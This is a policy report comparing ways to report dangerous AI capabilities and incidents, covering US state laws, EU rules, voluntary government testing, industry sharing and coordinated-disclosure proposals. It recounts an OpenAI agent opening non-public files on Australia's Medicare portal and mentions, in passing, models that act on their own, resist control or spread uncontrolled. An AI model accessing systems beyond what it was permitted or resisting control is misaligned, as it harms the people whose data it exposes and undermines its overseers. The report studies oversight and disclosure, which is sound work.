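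Article 78 does not specify how anyone would check that the cybersecurity is adequate. A 2023 regulation requires each EU institution to assess its own cybersecurity at least every two years, under the supervision of a joint board. In 2022, before that regulation, an outside audit by the European Court of Auditors found that the institutions' preparedness did not match the threats they faced. A developer could not learn from an institution-wide assessment or that audit how the AI Office stores a particular model report.

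In November 2025 the AI Office opened a separate whistleblower tool where anyone with a professional connection to a model's provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach files and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions and report progress without learning who they are. The office promises "certified" encryption.

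The tool suits the employee in the opening scenario better than the four researchers. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors as well as employees. The four researchers have no professional tie to the developer, and a dangerous capability isn't in itself a breach. They could instead email a member of the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the member who receives the email has no duty to raise it.

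### Voluntary channels to government testers

The United States has had no general federal duty to report AI test results since 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that created one. Developers share results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed, because they have agreed to. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, works on a similar basis. It is not a regulator, so it can't demand a model or fine a company for refusing.

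A developer may prefer this arrangement because it can negotiate in advance who will see the results and how they will be sent, which an outsider using a state portal can't do. The government testers can run the model themselves, so they don't have to trust the developer's transcripts. But a developer can also end the cooperation or withhold a bad result, and neither body has a public deadline for companies to report one.

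American and British law both protect what the testers receive. In the United States, the exemption from disclosure for confidential commercial information covers much of what a company would send. If the agreement is a *cooperative research and development agreement*, a common contract between federal laboratories and companies, the agency also may not disclose the company's trade secrets and can protect jointly produced results for up to five years. The British Freedom of Information Act exempts information that an authority received from someone else in confidence, if that person could sue over its release. An unsolicited email from four strangers may not meet that test, so the team should ask the institute to agree to confidentiality before sending the prompts.

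Under a scheme called GovAssure, independent reviewers check British government departments' critical systems against a common framework. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that reviews of 58 such systems had found significant gaps, including basic controls at a low level of maturity. It didn't publish results for each system. In the United States, yearly evaluations of each agency's information security cover the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

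### Warnings between companies

The members of the Frontier Model Forum also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber risks.

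This is one of the few channels that accept a bare capability result. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak from a competitor can test its own model the same day, without waiting for a government to decide what to classify. But the agreement is private, so outsiders can't read its security terms or find out how quickly members share a finding and whether anyone audits the recipients. The four researchers couldn't use it directly, but a member they trusted could pass on their warning.

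Forum members can also report concerns outside the Forum. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, yet Axios identified Amazon's report as the one that led the US government to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. A company that believes a competitor's model is dangerous may have good reasons to tell the government, but the competitor may suspect a commercial motive.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

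In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It would connect governments, so researchers and companies could use it only through their own officials. If an uncontrolled AI agent began to spread through computers in both countries, an early message could help the other side contain it and prevent officials from mistaking it for a deliberate attack.

The announcement established much less than the laws in California or Europe. It gave the public no definition of an incident, deadline, encryption standard or way to check compliance. The two governments may settle these privately. They would also need to decide how much to reveal, because they are intelligence adversaries. A message that a model can break a certain kind of encryption could warn the other government but also give it useful intelligence, so a good first message would probably describe the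 effects of an incident and leave out the method.

Earlier crises suggest that getting an answer may be harder than setting up a channel. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a line for such calls.

### The channels compared

| Channel and status | Who reports | What | How fast | Security promised | Who verifies it |
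|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents (in force) | Frontier developers must; the public may | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | A "secure" portal and a public-records exemption | State assessors, with confidential results |
| California, internal use (in force) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments | Normally every three months | As above, plus access only for staff with a need to know | As above |
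| New York (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries | A secure portal, a public-records exemption and limited access to summaries | The state comptroller can audit the department |
| EU Code of Practice (in force for signatories) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Model reports and serious incidents | By release for model reports; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Article 78: confidentiality, cybersecurity and deletion | The institutions themselves, a joint board and the Court of Auditors |
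| EU whistleblower tool (in force) | People with a professional tie to a developer | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | No deadline | "Certified" encryption and an anonymous inbox | An unspecified certifier |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | Mostly developers with agreements | Models and test results | As agreed | The terms of each agreement and records exemptions | Government-wide security reviews |
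| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary) | Member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No public deadline | A private agreement | No public verifier |
| US-China channel (announced) | The two governments | AI incidents | No public deadline | No public standard | No public verifier |

Illinois will join the list in early 2027. For the four researchers, an agreed conversation with CAISI or the UK institute looks more promising than either state portal, because both bodies have the equipment to repeat a capability result and staff who can judge it.

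### The Medicare files

Even a suitable channel is useful only once somebody decides to report. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between 10 and 40 days.

OpenAI could have called the hotline of Australia's cyber security agency, which is open at all hours, and a first call would not have required any dangerous detail. The officials responsible for the portal most needed to know because, unless they had noticed the access themselves, they could not find out what the agent had opened or close the gap it had used until OpenAI told them.

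The delay exceeded New York's 72-hour limit and the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither applied, because New York's law had not yet taken effect and the portal was outside the EU. In California, opening files without causing death or injury would probably not have been a critical safety incident. Had it been one, OpenAI would have met the state's 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. OpenAI may have spent the time establishing what had happened, which is reasonable before making a full report but not before giving a short warning.

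New York's rule deals with this by counting the deadline from when there is a reasonable belief, instead of from the end of an investigation. The four researchers could adopt the same rule. If they agree before testing begins on a date for the first notice and who will send it, they won't have to decide this while they are still arguing about page 212.

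## Proposals for a dedicated AI reporting channel

No current US channel really suits an outsider who discovers a dangerous AI capability before anyone has used it. Several researchers have tried to design one. The most detailed plan is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which Joe O'Brien and five colleagues published in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and non-profits. They borrowed the basic idea from software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

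### How coordinated disclosure would work

Under the proposal, a report would take the following route:

1. A finder sends it to a central government office, the coordinator. Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report, and anyone else could do so voluntarily.
2. The coordinator's staff judge how serious the report is and what kind of danger it concerns.
3. They pass noteworthy reports to a working group for that danger. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group on biological weapons, CISA the one on cyberattacks and the NNSA the one on nuclear weapons.
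4. The working group checks the finding and plans a response, such as asking the developer to restrict access to the model or DNA companies to improve their screening.
5. If hundreds of people or more could die, the President and the National Security Council take over the coordination.

The proposal responds to four gaps in the US system of 2024. One, the *evaluation gap*, was that experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous, and a test written for one company's model might not work on another's. The proposal mostly leaves this problem to others, although it asks Congress to pay for more government testing.

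People had good reasons to keep quiet, which created a *reporting gap*. Companies feared that an agency with poor security would leak their trade secrets. A tester who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might break the Atomic Energy Act by receiving them, and someone who made a banned substance to check a model's recipe would commit a crime. People who still wanted to report had no obvious office to contact.

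Even if people found an office to report to, it might not have been able to do much. No office had both the task and the staff to sort reports and send them on (the *coordination gap*). No agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer dangers, such as a model that acts on its own and resists control (the *defence gap*). The coordinator would deal with those dangers itself until someone better suited took over.

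### The cyber and biological scenarios

In the proposal's cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in several industries. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

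In the biological scenario, academics test an AI design tool before its release. They find that its virus designs are more likely to work than those of earlier versions, and that it can design dangerous proteins that DNA companies' screening would miss. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator if the law requires it. If the law doesn't and the developer stays silent, the academics can tell the coordinator themselves. Many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, DNA companies and researchers develop better screening. The government might also require the tool to attach a signed certificate to each design, recording what the user asked for, so that DNA companies could look for signs of harmful intent.

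The cyber scenario ends better because the same model that finds a weakness also helps to fix it. In the biological scenario, the lead agency confirms the result by experiment in a Defense Department laboratory, which some finders would object to. The four researchers might not have sent their prompts if they had known that officials would do this, but finders have no say in it in the scenario. Both scenarios start before the model is on sale, so defenders have more time than the four researchers' report could give them.

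### Who would run it

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* considers four government bodies that could host the coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, already received some reports from AI developers. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice, had expertise in testing models, and companies might have spoken to it more freely because it was not a regulator. CISA had experience sharing warnings with private companies. An Energy Department office for emerging technologies had links to the NNSA and to classified testing facilities, but it was much smaller than the others.

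*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the plan, proposes that BIS run the reporting office. It estimates that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle about 67 a year, or slightly more than one a week.

The choice of BIS depended heavily on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to give the government safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its legal basis was a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration or the courts might overturn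 the requirement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, seven months after they published.

BIS therefore lost the reports that had made it the natural choice. It also enforces many export controls, which could discourage reporting by companies that fear penalties for transmitting a weapons-related finding. The AI Safety Institute's successor now looks like the better candidate, since it can run the models and has no power to punish. But it would first have to overcome doubts about its political independence.

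Both versions of the plan have a fallback that doesn't need Congress, in which an organisation outside government, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could act as coordinator. This organisation could hire people without waiting for clearances, but Kraprayoon and colleagues note that it might need protection from antitrust law before it could pass information between competing AI companies.

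### How the coordinator would protect reports

The proposal calls for "extremely robust" information security at the coordinator but doesn't define the phrase. Some of its more specific suggestions are useful. The coordinator would grade information by sensitivity and collect only what it needed to sort a report. When passing on a report, it would follow a standard such as NIST SP 800-53 and could choose protections ranging from the strict rules for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information to the looser Traffic Light Protocol.

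SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, so naming it without a confidentiality rating leaves the level of protection open.

The reporting form would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training methods, because competitors might steal them, but it would not exclude prompts or transcripts. It would ask for "a full accounting" of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, and for the location of the computers that trained the model. A thief who copied a year of these forms would know which models were worth stealing and where to look for them. Asking for this much detail is also hard to reconcile with the advice to collect as little as possible.

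Forwarding reports also increases the risk of a leak. The coordinator could send a report to a whole working group at once, "for example via a mailing list", although the proposal also mentions more secure methods. The draft biological group has a lead department and 11 other bodies, and at least three more bodies would sit in every group. If two people at each of these 15 bodies read the report, 30 people would have it. If each person had the illustrative 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. These figures exclude the companies and non-profits that would also belong to the group.

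For voluntary reports, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends written agreements like those the Department of Homeland Security already uses. An agency would promise to keep the information confidential, use it only for agreed purposes and follow a set procedure for public-records requests. The agreement would give the four researchers written answers to several of the questions they should ask an official. An agency that broke the agreement would have to notify the coordinator immediately, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to notify the finder.

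The proposal also doesn't name anyone to inspect the coordinator's own systems. It asks for ways to verify that reports are complete and accurate, which would be a check on the senders.

### Rival designs

Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers submit reports. To encourage reporting, a developer would receive other companies' information on risks only if it shared its own. Companies might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. Independent experts at universities and non-profits would receive information and advise the government, so the four researchers might be allowed to read other people's findings but not submit their own.

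Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a *national security case* before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The government could then examine the model and order all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses.

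This definition could cover a capability result before anyone was harmed, which the state laws in California and New York mostly don't. If the developer had claimed that its chatbot gave novices no significant help with biological weapons, it would arguably have 24 hours to report the four researchers' study after learning of it. Ortega acknowledges that a developer could avoid this by making fewer claims, and he suggests that the government review the document before release. His plan for transmitting reports is weaker. Developers would call an emergency phone line or send a form to a monitored email address, and he doesn't mention encrypting either.

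*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes the plan that would serve outsiders best. Anyone who found a flaw in an AI system would complete a standard form with the system's name, the time, a description and instructions for reproducing the problem. For harmful outputs, they would also report how often the outputs appeared. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the form to every affected developer, host and agency, and publish it after a delay. This makes sense for flaws, because a flaw in one model often appears in similar ones.

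For a biological finding, the instructions for reproducing the problem may be the most dangerous part of the form. The center would need to withhold them from most recipients and perhaps never publish them. Longpre and Appel do say the center should set suitable delays for sensitive flaws.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes the voluntary national hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed as one of several designs modelled on aviation. Since 1975, NASA has received more than two million safety reports from people in aviation. It removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. But when the railway regulator copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

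AI may be more like rail, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. A hub that also takes reports from outsiders would depend less on the companies' goodwill, but would still benefit from their help in checking claims.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries along seven dimensions: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the danger has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the sender's name, and what happens afterwards. They find that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, since fear of punishment discourages reporting. They also distinguish incidents from *issues*, which are hazardous conditions that haven't yet led to an incident. The four researchers have found an issue, and Wei and Heim think issues only experts can discover may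 need a separate channel. None of the seven dimensions covers how securely the recipient stores the reports.

| Proposal | Security standard | Who verifies the channel | Can an uncleared outsider report? | Does the finder learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | SP 800-53 as an example, with no required level | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
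| Kolt and colleagues | None named | Not specified | No, only developers | Not specified |
| Ortega | None named | Not specified | Not in the main plan, though he suggests adding consumers and companies that build on the models | A developer would learn of any fixes the agency ordered |
| Longpre and Appel | None in their summary | Not in their summary | Yes, and developers should accept anonymous reports | Yes, if the developer adopts the recommended reporting programme |

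Unless somebody fills in the verification column, a finder would have to rely on whatever general audits the host organisation already undergoes.

### Too many reports

If a law punishes companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they may report everything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that this could overwhelm the coordinator. It cites a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues on the difficulties at the CyberTipline, the US tip line for child sexual abuse material.

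The comparison isn't exact, because online platforms can find suspect images automatically and in huge numbers, whereas a careful study of what a model can do takes weeks. But a chatbot can write a plausible, worthless report in seconds, and AI has already increased the number of genuine findings in software security, as the thousands of entries in Anthropic's ledger show. Most of those findings wouldn't go to an office for dangerous capabilities, but a 2024 estimate of 1,000 reports a year may now be too low.

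The proposal says the coordinator should make clear that it wants only a small set of serious findings, and that everyone should use the same form. It also says officials should agree on a scale for deciding what to do with a report, much as CISA sorts software flaws into groups such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". Officials would need to agree on what each level means, because one might use "high" for a capability expected to cause ten deaths and another for one expected to cause a thousand.

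The coordinator could also give trusted testers an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. This would save time, but the four researchers, who were unknown to the office, would wait behind every routine report from a large company. The office could reduce this unfairness by reserving some staff time for unknown senders or by letting an established testing group vouch for them.

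Raising the threshold for reports would cut the volume too, but companies can exploit a narrow rule. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from disclosing a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Some companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Several experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal pointed out that a high threshold could also miss a danger that grows in small steps.

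Under-reporting is probably a worse problem than over-reporting at the start. Officials can discard reports they don't need, and they could use the first few hundred to decide where to set the reporting threshold. But they can't learn from results that companies never send or never produce. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing thoroughly.

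### One coordinator or several specialised recipients

The best argument for a single coordinator is that a finder would know whom to contact. The four researchers would not have to work out which of a dozen offices handles biology and AI. Companies would have one set of requirements to follow. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal incident-reporting requirements across 22 agencies. A central office could also notice that three teams had found the same ability in three different models, even if each report looked minor on its own.

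Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies might be better recipients for findings in their own fields. A biosecurity agency employs people who can read the transcripts, while a general office with 15 staff might have one biologist or none. If the office has to forward the file anyway, it adds a delay and more readers. A central archive would also be a more valuable target than any single agency's files, and the whole system would depend on one office's budget and leadership. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 shows how quickly a new administration can remove part of such a system.

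The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 proposal centralises only the receipt of reports and leaves the response to specialised agencies. It would also let a company that already knew someone at the health department report directly to that person. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much information the central office should hold, and the office doesn't need the dangerous details.

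A coordinator could accept only the kind of short notice that the four researchers would send to a stranger. Its staff would give the notice a case number, find a specialist at the health department and put the researchers in touch with that person. The researchers would then send the prompts and transcripts directly to the specialist, encrypted with the specialist's key. For most purposes the coordinator would need to know only the type of danger, the rough strength of the evidence and, once the specialist had it, the name of the model.

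Under this arrangement, a stolen list of notices would still be an attention hazard, and the coordinator couldn't tell whether two teams had used the same prompt. Each specialised agency would also need its own secure system and someone to answer messages. But a break-in at the central office would not expose every reported transcript. The case number would also let the coordinator tell the four researchers when the specialist had finished and whether the government had acted, without including any biology in the reply.
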